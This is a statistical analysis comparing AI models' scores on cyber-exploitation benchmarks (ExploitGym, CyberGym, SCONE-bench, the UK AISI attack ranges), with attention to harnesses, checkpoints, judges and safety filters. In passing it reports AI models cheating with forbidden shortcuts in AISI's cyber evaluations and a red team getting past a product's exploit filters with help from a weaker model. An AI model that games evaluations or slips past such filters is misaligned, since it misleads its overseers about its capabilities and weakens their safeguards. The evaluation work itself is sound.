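Both models attempted the same tasks, so we can compare them task by task. We worked out the following counts from Wang and colleagues' diagram of the overlap.

| | GPT-5.5 solved it | GPT-5.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview solved it | 91 | 66 |
| Mythos Preview failed | 29 | 712 |

Both models solved 91 tasks and neither solved another 712, so the comparison depends on the 95 tasks that only one model solved. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and we would expect each model to solve about 47 or 48 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Mythos Preview solved 66, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

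McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, puts this into one number:

(66 − 29)² ÷ (66 + 29) = 14.4

If the two models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 14.4 or higher about once in 7,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 18 to 56 tasks.

The test assumes that the tasks are independent, which isn't quite true. The 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from 161 projects, and a model that knows one project well may solve several of its tasks. But this clustering would have to nearly quadruple the variance for the result to fall below 3.84.

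Chance variation across tasks does not explain the lead, but a difference in engineering still could. The test compares Mythos Preview in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, using the prompt each was given, so the test value would still be 14.4 if the whole lead came from a better harness or prompt.

By the same test, the difference of 16 in captured flags is probably within sampling error. Wang and colleagues did not publish how many flags both models captured, but the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only if Mythos Preview captured at least 185 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags. On intended flaws, Mythos Preview solved 76% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved. If it captured the same proportion of GPT-5.5's flags, about 159, the statistic would be 2.2.

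We also don't know how many tasks both models solved with defences on, but in that case it doesn't matter. The lowest possible value is 24² ÷ 66 = 8.7, which occurs if they solved none of the same tasks.

### The six-hour runs

Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues made their six-hour runs only with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Between hours two and six, Opus 4.6's successes rose from 15 to 16 and Mythos Preview's from 127 to 204.

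Two hours is evidently too short to show all that Mythos Preview can do. It may also be too short for GPT-5.5, but there is no six-hour curve for that model. We can't compare Mythos Preview's 204 with GPT-5.5's 120, because Mythos Preview had six hours and GPT-5.5 had two. We also can't safely assume that GPT-5.5 would level off as Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI later reported that its GPT-5.6 models improve on ExploitGym when they reason more.

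The 127 is odd because Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in two hours in the main test. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from an institute that helped build the benchmark, gives both numbers, but neither it nor the paper explains the difference. If we took 127 as Mythos Preview's two-hour score, its lead over GPT-5.5 would fall from 37 tasks to 7.

A drop of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Under McNemar's test, it would be within normal variation only if Mythos Preview's 157 tasks and the 127 had fewer than 25 in common. They had at least 45 in common. The six-hour runs added only 49 tasks to the 190 that the seven models had already solved between them, so at least 78 of the 127 were among those 190, and Mythos Preview had solved all but 33 of the 190.

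The running conditions probably differed. A model that knows it has six hours may explore longer before it commits to a plan, so 127 may not be a fair two-hour score. Slower servers would also reduce the number of successes by the two-hour mark. The change in conditions seems to have moved one model's score by almost as much as the gap between the two models.

### Is Mythos Preview simply the better model?

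Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 186 tasks between them in the main test, 29 more than Mythos Preview alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different strategies or patterns of reasoning, and suggest that pooling results from several models would cover more flaws.

Pooling would certainly help, but running Mythos Preview twice might help almost as much. Two hours into the six-hour test, it had yet to solve at least 30 of the 157 tasks it had solved originally. Luck therefore probably explains some of the 95 tasks that only one model solved. To find out how far the models specialise, testers would have to run each one several times and check whether the tasks solved by two different models overlap less than those solved in two runs of the same model.

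The kernel tasks are the best evidence that the two models specialise. GPT-5.5 solved 22 and Mythos Preview 12, so at least 10 of the 29 tasks that only GPT-5.5 solved were kernel tasks, although the kernel makes up 21% of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 also led on the kernel with defences on, by 8 to 3. These numbers are small, and in an exact version of the paired test, 22 to 12 is statistically significant only if both models solved at least seven of the same kernel tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't publish that overlap.

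ExploitGym calls kernel success "an especially important signal of advanced exploitation capability" because the memory layout is hard to predict, many of the flaws depend on timing, and a crash gives the attacker little feedback. Cheng and colleagues accurately describe Mythos Preview as "one of only two reported models able to frequently develop kernel exploits", but they leave out that the other model developed nearly twice as many.

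Ordinary programs make up 58% of the benchmark and account for almost all of Mythos Preview's lead. If the three kinds of software counted equally, Mythos Preview would average 15.8% and GPT-5.5 13.2%, and the lead would be 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.1.

A single ranking doesn't show these differences. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Such an index is useful for tracking general ability over time, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could do everything GPT-5.5 could. The kernel results are more relevant to deciding whether a restriction protects the Linux kernel.

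### Unequal conditions

All the models received the same prompt, but Mythos Preview also had a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads when it starts and treats as standing instructions. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that all models ran with identical prompts. The ExploitGym paper is more specific and is probably right. Two of the five people who wrote Anthropic's account, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the paper.

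The paper doesn't describe the contents of the file, so we can't tell how much it helped. The effect could have been large, since even generic coaching helped GPT-5.5 a good deal on ExploitBench. If the file told Mythos Preview to keep to the intended flaw, for example, it would have raised the count of 157 without raising the 226 flags. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that giving every model the same instructions may have favoured one of them, and that tailored instructions might raise the scores.

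Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself, while OpenAI did not run the GPT-5.5 trials. The academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, and companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. OpenAI and Google employees are among the authors too, so Anthropic wasn't the only company with a stake in the paper.

The judging also differed. For most models, two judges scored each captured flag, one using GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and the other Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and people settled disagreements. The two judges agreed on 294 of 313 flags. Only the Claude judge scored the flags from the trials that Anthropic ran.

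Wang and colleagues checked both judges against their own verdicts on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them every time. The Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated bug, or about 7%, and made no other mistakes. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong and its lead would fall to 32.

With only 28 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 23%. At that rate, about 21 successes would be wrong, and the lead would fall to 16. Having a second judge review Mythos Preview's 226 flags would remove most of this uncertainty without any new attempts.

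Lee and Brumley object that each model ran in only one vendor CLI, so the score doesn't directly measure the model. They also prefer fixed automatic checks to a language-model judge, but the first objection is more serious here. Each model ran in a harness built by its maker, so the difference of 37 is a reasonable estimate of the gap that remains with ordinary commercial tooling. It doesn't estimate the gap after serious engineering, because Wang and colleagues supplied no tools made for analysing or exploiting flaws.

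We also can't compare the two models at equal cost, because the paper gives no costs for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or about $260 per success counting the failures.

### Which model ran out of time?

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The average run times seem to show the opposite pattern, at 70 minutes per task for GPT-5.5 and 102 for Mythos Preview.

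Mythos Preview's successes took an average of 55 minutes and GPT-5.5's took 50. If attempts that captured a flag through other flaws took as long as that model's successes, the attempts without a flag averaged 118 minutes for Mythos Preview and 76 for GPT-5.5.

An average of 118 minutes is hard to reconcile with a timeout rate of 24%. About half of the attempts neither captured a flag nor timed out, and these would have had to last 117 minutes on average. Swapping the two percentages only lowers that figure to 116, so mixed-up labels can't be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview may have timed its work to finish just before the deadline, or the 24% may leave out some runs that the limit cut short. Either way, Mythos Preview used nearly all the available time on the tasks it couldn't solve.

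Mythos Preview also worked more slowly. GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls per task, compared with 289 for Mythos Preview, and made almost twice as many per minute. Calls differ in size, so this is only a rough measure of work. But the time limit probably held Mythos Preview back more than GPT-5.5, as the six-hour curve also suggests.

### Giving up early

Opus 4.6 had 15 successes and Opus 4.7 had 7, a difference that could be luck. But Opus 4.6 also captured 36 flags to Opus 4.7's 9, which is too large a difference for chance to explain. The results aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic ran the trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

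The likely cause is that Opus 4.7, the newer model, stopped early. For every other model, the average attempt took longer than the average success, as expected if a model keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of time or approaches. Opus 4.7's average success took 22 minutes but its average attempt took only 14, so it usually abandoned a task before spending as long as a typical success required. To address this, Wang and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 one step below its highest reasoning setting, but it still stopped early.

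Stopping early also saved money. Opus 4.7 cost $3.40 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $21.76, so the newer model had about half the successes for less than a sixth of the price. Opus 4.7 could have attempted every task six times for the same total. It might have had more than 15 successes that way, unless it stopped early on the same flaws each time. Wang and colleagues ran each task only once, so their results don't show whether it would.

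GPT-5.5 also stopped early, though less often. If the 36% timeout rate is right, about 365 of its attempts ended before the time limit without a flag, after an average of 37 minutes. Some of the vulnerabilities in those attempts must be unexploitable, so stopping was sensible. But on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 often stopped too soon unless messages told it to continue. Codex CLI ran without these messages in ExploitGym's main test, so some of Mythos Preview's 37-task lead may be due to GPT-5.5 stopping too soon.

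## Small gaps on CyberGym, SCONE-bench and a UK attack range

Mythos Preview's leads on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are too large for luck to explain. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for the gaps in three other comparisons from the spring and early summer of 2026. One had a gap of 1.8 percentage points, another used twelve tasks, and the third ran each model ten times.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 on CyberGym

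On CyberGym, the agent gets a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, typically about 24 words, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues compile the programs with sanitizers, which are checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The agent only has to cause the crash, so a perfect score on CyberGym would correspond to the second-lowest of ExploitBench's five tiers.

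Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reported that the model solved 83.8% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. Each model had one attempt per task, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5's safety filters. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

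The Decoder put the three main scores in one table and reported that, according to OpenAI, the new model outperformed Mythos. OpenAI claims a new state of the art on CyberGym and calls 85.6% "the highest CyberGym score we have measured from a single model", but its text doesn't mention Mythos 5. The Decoder's table also covers two other benchmarks but has no Mythos 5 score for either, so the comparison between the two models depends only on the 1.8-point gap on CyberGym.

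A lead of 1.8 points is 27 tasks (1,290 to 1,263). As on ExploitGym, the role of chance depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. If *d* is the proportion of such tasks, *g* is the lead as a proportion and *n* is the number of tasks, then:

standard error of the lead = √[(d − g²) ÷ n]

If the models disagree on 10% of tasks, the standard error is √[(0.10 − 0.018²) ÷ 1,507] = 0.0081, or 0.8 points, and the lead is 2.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 20%, the standard error is 1.2 points and the lead is 1.6 standard errors. By the usual convention, a lead of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead meets that threshold only if the models disagree on no more than about 190 tasks, or 12.6%.

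| Lead on CyberGym | Points | Standard errors at 10% disagreement | Standard errors at 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber over Mythos 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber over GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

Neither announcement lists results task by task, so the rate of disagreement on CyberGym is unknown. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 26% of tasks. The same calculation for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym also gives 26%, but those two disagreed on only 10.6% because they tended to solve the same tasks, so a figure near 10% is plausible for CyberGym too.

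On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests, and different harnesses may increase the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses. Its success rate was similar in each, but the four runs combined solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best run alone.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but more than a third come from ten projects. Even at 10% disagreement, the lead would fall below the usual threshold if this clustering raised the variance by about a quarter.

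So it's not clear that GPT-5.5-Cyber has a lead that needs explaining. CyberGym also doesn't show a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although on ExploitBench bare Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) on 18 bugs and bare GPT-5.5 on none.

### Why the top CyberGym scores bunch together

Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated for three reasons. First, about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify the intended bug, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum score. Second, the prompt doesn't make it clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. Third, the best models already crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any crash counts. Epoch AI suspects that the real maximum is below 95% because of the second and third reasons.

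Anthropic's results support this. Mythos 5 crashed the program in 99.4% of tasks but earned credit in only 83.8%. In about 235 of the roughly 244 tasks it failed, it crashed the program but not in a way that counted. It crashed the program in about 35 more tasks than Mythos Preview did, but earned credit in only about 11 more.

A crash may not count because the model triggered a different bug that the repair left in place. In Wang and colleagues' original tests, 759 inputs crashed the repaired program, and 35 of these still crashed the latest version. Those 35 revealed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, so some attempts scored as failures had found real bugs. In 18 cases, the official repair was incomplete, so Wang and colleagues switched to a later version that fully fixed the flaw.

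A model could therefore score higher by aiming more carefully at the described flaw, without getting any better at finding or triggering flaws. A clearer prompt might be enough to produce that gain. Neither company describes its prompt or harness alongside its CyberGym score, so different instructions could account for the 27-task gap.

Estimates of the share of faulty tasks vary. Wang and colleagues checked 300 descriptions by hand and 4% failed, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5%. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of tasks, but they looked for more kinds of fault. The higher figure would leave much less room for real differences among the top models.

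*CyberGym Benchmark*, an unofficial wiki page, lists a score of 88.45% for MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models and specialised agents. If that score is right, GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% was at most a record for a single model. MDASH also leads Mythos Preview by five points. The comparison can't show how much of that lead comes from using several models and how much from the harness, the software around them, so the page goes too far in attributing all of it to the harness.

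Differences between models can be much larger when the task is to write a full exploit. Anthropic also tested its models on crashes in Firefox 147, where success required running code to copy a secret. In the same harness, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On CyberGym, Mythos 5 led Mythos Preview by 0.7 points and Opus 4.8 by 5.7. The Firefox trials aren't independent, since a model could choose the same promising bug repeatedly, but they show that CyberGym scores are a poor guide to how models perform in the later stages of an attack.

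CyberGym's successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, adds finding and repairing flaws, with tasks from 139 projects. The comparison table on Anthropic's page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, includes two cybersecurity tests, neither of them CyberGym.

### Twelve contracts on SCONE-bench

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. On SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, a model has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals the contract's funds in a local simulation.

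For their May 2026 results, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real-life exploits became public after 1 January 2026. Every tested model's training data ended before then, so it is unlikely to have included the thefts. Each model had eight tries per contract, and its best result counted. Cheng and colleagues converted the tokens each model stole to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Mythos Preview took a total of $35 million, which was $15 million, or about 75%, more than the next model.

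Mythos Preview's lead may be much smaller in contracts exploited than in dollars. It exploited all 12 contracts. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit the contract labelled "truebit", and only Mythos Preview exploited the one labelled "makina". Cheng and colleagues don't name the runner-up. If it was Opus 4.7 and it missed only makina, Mythos Preview led by 12 contracts to 11.

Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the dollar gap to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every contract, but they also say that newer models steal more with a given exploit. They did not publish each contract's dollar value, so makina's share of the $15 million gap is unknown. Mythos Preview stole an average of $2.9 million per contract, so its lead equals about five average contracts. If the runner-up missed fewer than five, the contracts it missed were unusually valuable, Mythos Preview stole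 more from the contracts that both models exploited, or both.

A total that depends on one or two large contracts can change a lot with the choice of contracts. Bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate this sensitivity, redraws the tasks at random from the same set, allowing repeats. If the whole $15 million came from one contract, a random draw of 12 from the same 12 would miss it 35% of the time ((11/12)^12), and the lead would then disappear. If it came from two contracts, the draw would miss both 11% of the time.

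The eight-try limit also makes it hard to say that the other models couldn't exploit makina. A model with a 20% chance of success on each try would fail all eight about 17% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the amount Anthropic's models steal in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. A single valuable contract could change this rate considerably. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12 contracts, so a later model can only improve by stealing more from them.

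SCONE-bench provides no evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5, because the published chart includes only Anthropic models. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview beat all the other models they evaluated on three benchmarks, but on SCONE-bench the only published comparisons are with earlier Anthropic models.

Epoch AI includes SCONE-bench in its cyber index and lists it among the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview made a big jump. Epoch describes the benchmark as a set of 405 contracts, but it took Mythos Preview's score of 100% from Cheng and colleagues' remark about the 12. If the older models' scores come from the full set, part of the jump is due to the change of tasks.

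### Ten runs on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, for models to attack. On one of them, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company network that nobody is defending and has to complete a 32-step attack.

At the end of April 2026, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Five successes can't split more evenly than that, and with so few runs the result was compatible both with the models being equally capable and with a large difference between them. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) nonetheless presented it as evidence that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing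 faster than expected.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which is a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios had reported two successful runs for GPT-5.5.

Even 6 to 3 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them in ten runs each, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 37% of the time. This p-value of 0.37, from Fisher's exact test, is above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

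A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the models are equal, either. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they used Fisher's test to check whether models had memorised CyberGym's flaws. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 5.6% of the 142 later ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the result doesn't rule out a substantial one.

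AISI's second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", provides a little more evidence. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, while every other model had completed it in 0 of 10, according to Epoch AI. That difference alone gives p = 0.21. An exact test on both ranges, stratified by range, gives p = 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Mythos 5's results show how uncertain such small counts are. AISI reports in Anthropic's system card that Mythos 5 matched the newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, completing it in 6 of 10 attempts, but never completed Cooling Tower. Mythos 5 may be worse at attacking industrial systems, or Mythos Preview may have succeeded there by chance. AISI drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability in this area.

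The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attacks, because a run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 3 both count as failures. No model has finished all 23 steps of "Doing Life", a newer, better-protected range. But AISI reported that Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other model, while Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

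### Two versions called Mythos Preview

The claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal came partly from timing. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners the stronger "April" version on 7 April, but the comparison AISI published about three weeks later still used its results from an earlier checkpoint. Because both versions had the same name, readers could reasonably assume that the 3 of 10 result described the model Glasswing partners were using.

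Epoch AI points out that people who called the models equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early checkpoint. It was a mistake to apply that finding to the April version. On Epoch AI's index, the April version is 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 is 1 to 5 months ahead (90% confidence intervals). The intervals overlap slightly, so the index supports a lead for the April version over GPT-5.5 but leaves its size very uncertain.

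The improvement between checkpoints is also hard to measure from The Last Ones alone. The early version completed it in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10, so Fisher's test again gives p = 0.37. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it was stronger. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do.

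The two models also looked equal partly because some tests were too easy to show which was better. Only six tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

The same confusion could arise with Mythos 5, because AISI also tested early checkpoints of that model. If the final version is stronger, the result of 6 of 10 on The Last Ones may underestimate it. Comparisons between models should therefore name the checkpoint along with the harness and budget. Any judgment of whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview should be based on the version that partners received.

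### When a small gap needs explaining

Asking whether tooling or a better model caused a gap makes little sense if the gap might disappear in a repeat test. The gap also needs to be larger than the differences that scoring and set-up could produce. Whether or not GPT-5.5-Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is luck, it is much smaller than the 6.5 points that Ding and Wu's stricter grading took off a single model's score. Adding more tasks would reduce the standard error but not the differences due to scoring and set-up.

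Cheating can distort scores in a similar way. AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. If one model uses forbidden shortcuts more often than another, its lead of a few tasks may come from those shortcuts rather than from better exploit writing.

A larger gap can be just as hard to interpret if the models attempted different tasks. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the companies' scores come from different tasks. Irregular told Epoch AI in June that scores from different companies were comparable. If that is still true, the 15-point lead is meaningful, but without shared tasks, nobody can check it by comparing the models' results task by task.

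Comparing models on more benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. If two equally good models were compared on 15 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. A company that chose which benchmark to announce could often find a lead, so a single significant result in a press release deserves less weight than the same result in a comparison that the testers planned in advance.

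Mythos Preview's 6 to 3 result on AISI's range would mean little alone, but the model also led on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which different people built and scored in different ways. Because the tests agree, the range result makes a real lead slightly more likely, though it can't show how large the lead is or what caused it.

More runs would help most on the attack range. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 42 runs per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Using it would take fewer runs than repeating every test 42 times.

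## GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym under four setups

GPT-5.5's published scores on ExploitGym range from 0% to 25.95%. OpenAI reported the highest score in June 2026, along with 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, its version for vetted defenders. Both scores are higher than the 17.5% Mythos Preview got in the academic test in May, but OpenAI didn't publish its test conditions, so they may not show that it had closed the gap. Seventeen days later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for its next models, reported 15.1% for GPT-5.5.

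In the table, the May results come from Wang and colleagues and the others from OpenAI.

| Result | Score | Filters | Time limit | Harness | Attempts per task | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, May | 0% | On | 2 hours | Codex CLI | 1 | Intended flaw |
| GPT-5.5, May | 13.4% | Off | 2 hours | Codex CLI | 1 | Intended flaw |
| GPT-5.5, June | 25.95% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
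| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June | 39.5% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, July | 15.1% | Reduced | 2 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What safety filters do to a score

With OpenAI's default filters on, Wang and colleagues got no exploits from GPT-5.5. The few attempts that used a tool averaged 4.4 model calls and were still surveying the target when the filters stopped them. Without filters, attempts averaged 375 calls. The result with filters on therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 writes exploits.

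Switching off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. In the unfiltered runs, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Wang and colleagues mention no refusals by GPT-5.5, so it probably lost few tasks to refusals.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. An ordinary user who asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a published flaw gets a warning or a refusal. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, can get the exploit but no help with using it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also helps with use on live systems, for authorised work. Wang and colleagues ran their tests through Trusted Access for Cyber and describe the filters as disabled, but OpenAI describes them as reduced for members. If some filtering remained, the score of 120 tasks may be too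 low.

An ordinary account would have made no progress on ExploitGym with the standard prompt. Only approved defenders, or attackers who bypass the filters, could get the 120 exploits. Wang and colleagues didn't test how hard the filters are to bypass.

A filtered product can also score above zero. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Mythos 5.1 for selected users and Fable 5.1, which has stricter filters, for the public. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5.1's filters flag, so Anthropic considers Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On the Firefox 147 test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5.1 would therefore score about 9%, even though it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1.

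Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's filters. The company spent about 74 hours on this and got a working exploit in four sessions. In each of those sessions, a second, weaker model supplied the decisive parts.

### From 120 tasks to 233

OpenAI reported both June scores in one sentence, without the time limit, harness, reasoning setting, number of attempts or scoring rule. For the score of 25.95%, OpenAI probably ran the full set of 898 tasks and counted the solved ones, because 233 out of 898 is 25.95%. Anthropic's later ExploitGym results use a version with 869 tasks, and no whole number out of 869 rounds to 25.95%. An average over several runs could also give this figure.

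GPT-5.5 gained 113 tasks, and the original gap was 37:

share of the gap closed = (233 − 120) ÷ 37 = 3.05, or 305%

A share above 100% means the trailing model has passed the leader's original score, here by 76 tasks. Luck can't explain a rise this large. Even if the two GPT-5.5 runs had no successes in common, McNemar's test would give 113² ÷ 353 = 36, far above the threshold of 3.84. Filters can't explain it either, because they were already off for the score of 120.

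The scoring rule could explain most of the gain. If OpenAI counted every captured flag, its result should be compared with GPT-5.5's 210 flags in the academic run, and the gain was only 23 tasks. That is still more than the 16-flag gap to Mythos Preview, so 144% of the gap would be closed. OpenAI's description of ExploitGym mentions unauthorised code execution, which capturing a flag proves, but not the rule about the intended flaw. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI counted every flag, since the description is only one clause long.

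GPT-5.5 may also have had more time, which would have helped because it ran out of time on 36% of tasks in the academic run. A better harness could matter as much. OpenAI later roughly tripled the score of its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and by condensing long conversations.

OpenAI may also have used a higher reasoning setting or allowed several attempts per task. In August, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, but it was describing GPT-5.6. It called its June CyberGym result a "single-model" score, which rules out a combination of models but not repeated attempts.

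### The same model at 15.1%

OpenAI describes July's 15.1% as GPT-5.5's peak pass rate under the two-hour limit. "Peak" probably means the best of several reasoning settings, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day, shows how scores change with reasoning effort. On 898 tasks, 15.1% is about 136 successes, 16 more than in the academic run. By this measure, GPT-5.5 closed 43% of the gap.

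The July score of 15.1% almost certainly counts only flags captured through the intended flaws. In the academic run, GPT-5.5 captured flags on 23.4% of tasks in two hours, so a count of all flags should have been much higher.

GPT-5.5's rise from 120 to 136 solved tasks may be luck. It would be statistically significant only if GPT-5.5 solved at least 95 (79%) of the original 120 tasks again, which would be a high rate of agreement between runs. For comparison, two hours into its six-hour run, Mythos Preview had solved at most 81% of the tasks it solved in the main test.

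Faster servers may also have helped. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on a test version of its service that responds faster than the public one, so GPT-5.5 could do more work in two hours.

June's 233 tasks are much harder to reconcile with July's 136. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from earlier ones, but 97 tasks is a large difference. GPT-5.5's score on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find and trigger flaws in complex software, also fell from 63.1% to 45.8% between the two announcements. The cause probably affects both benchmarks, as the time limit or the number of attempts would, so ExploitGym's scoring rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

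If GPT-5.5 had six hours per task in June but only two in July, that would explain much of the difference, though perhaps not all of it. With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview solved 77 more tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 79 more, but GPT-5.5 would have needed to solve 97 more. GPT-5.5 may also have had six hours in July, since OpenAI's results table lists its 15.1% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's six-hour score, and then the time limit would explain none of the difference. Most likely, OpenAI changed several conditions at once.

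### Has GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview scored 157 with a single two-hour attempt per task and 204 with six hours. OpenAI left out the conditions we need to decide which of these results to compare with GPT-5.5's 233.

| What the 233 might count | Mythos Preview's closest result | GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws, two hours | 157 | +76 |
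| Intended flaws, six hours | 204 | +29 |
| All flags, two hours | 226 | +7 |
| All flags, six hours | About 300 to 360 (estimate) | About −70 to −130 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because Wang and colleagues didn't publish the number of flags Mythos Preview captured in six hours. The lower figure is correct if its flags rose by the same number as its successes (77), and the higher one if they rose by the same percentage (61%).

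The first row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's two-hour score of 15.1%. In the other rows, GPT-5.5 ranges from modestly ahead to far behind. If GPT-5.5's 233 solved tasks came from two or more attempts, that total would not be exceptional, because Mythos Preview's two-hour and six-hour runs together solved between 204 and 239.

The most comparable scores are from the two-hour runs, in which Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved about 136. This lead of 21 tasks is probably too large to be luck. If Mythos Preview solved 76% of the tasks GPT-5.5 solved, as it did in the academic test, McNemar's test would give a chi-squared statistic of 5.1 (p ≈ 0.02). But Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and OpenAI ran GPT-5.5, on faster servers than the public gets, so the lead may not come from the models alone.

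Anthropic's later tests don't settle the question. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic charted the successes of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at two and six hours, and in September it did the same for Mythos 5.1. It didn't give the counts in the text, writing only that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 at two hours and that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5.

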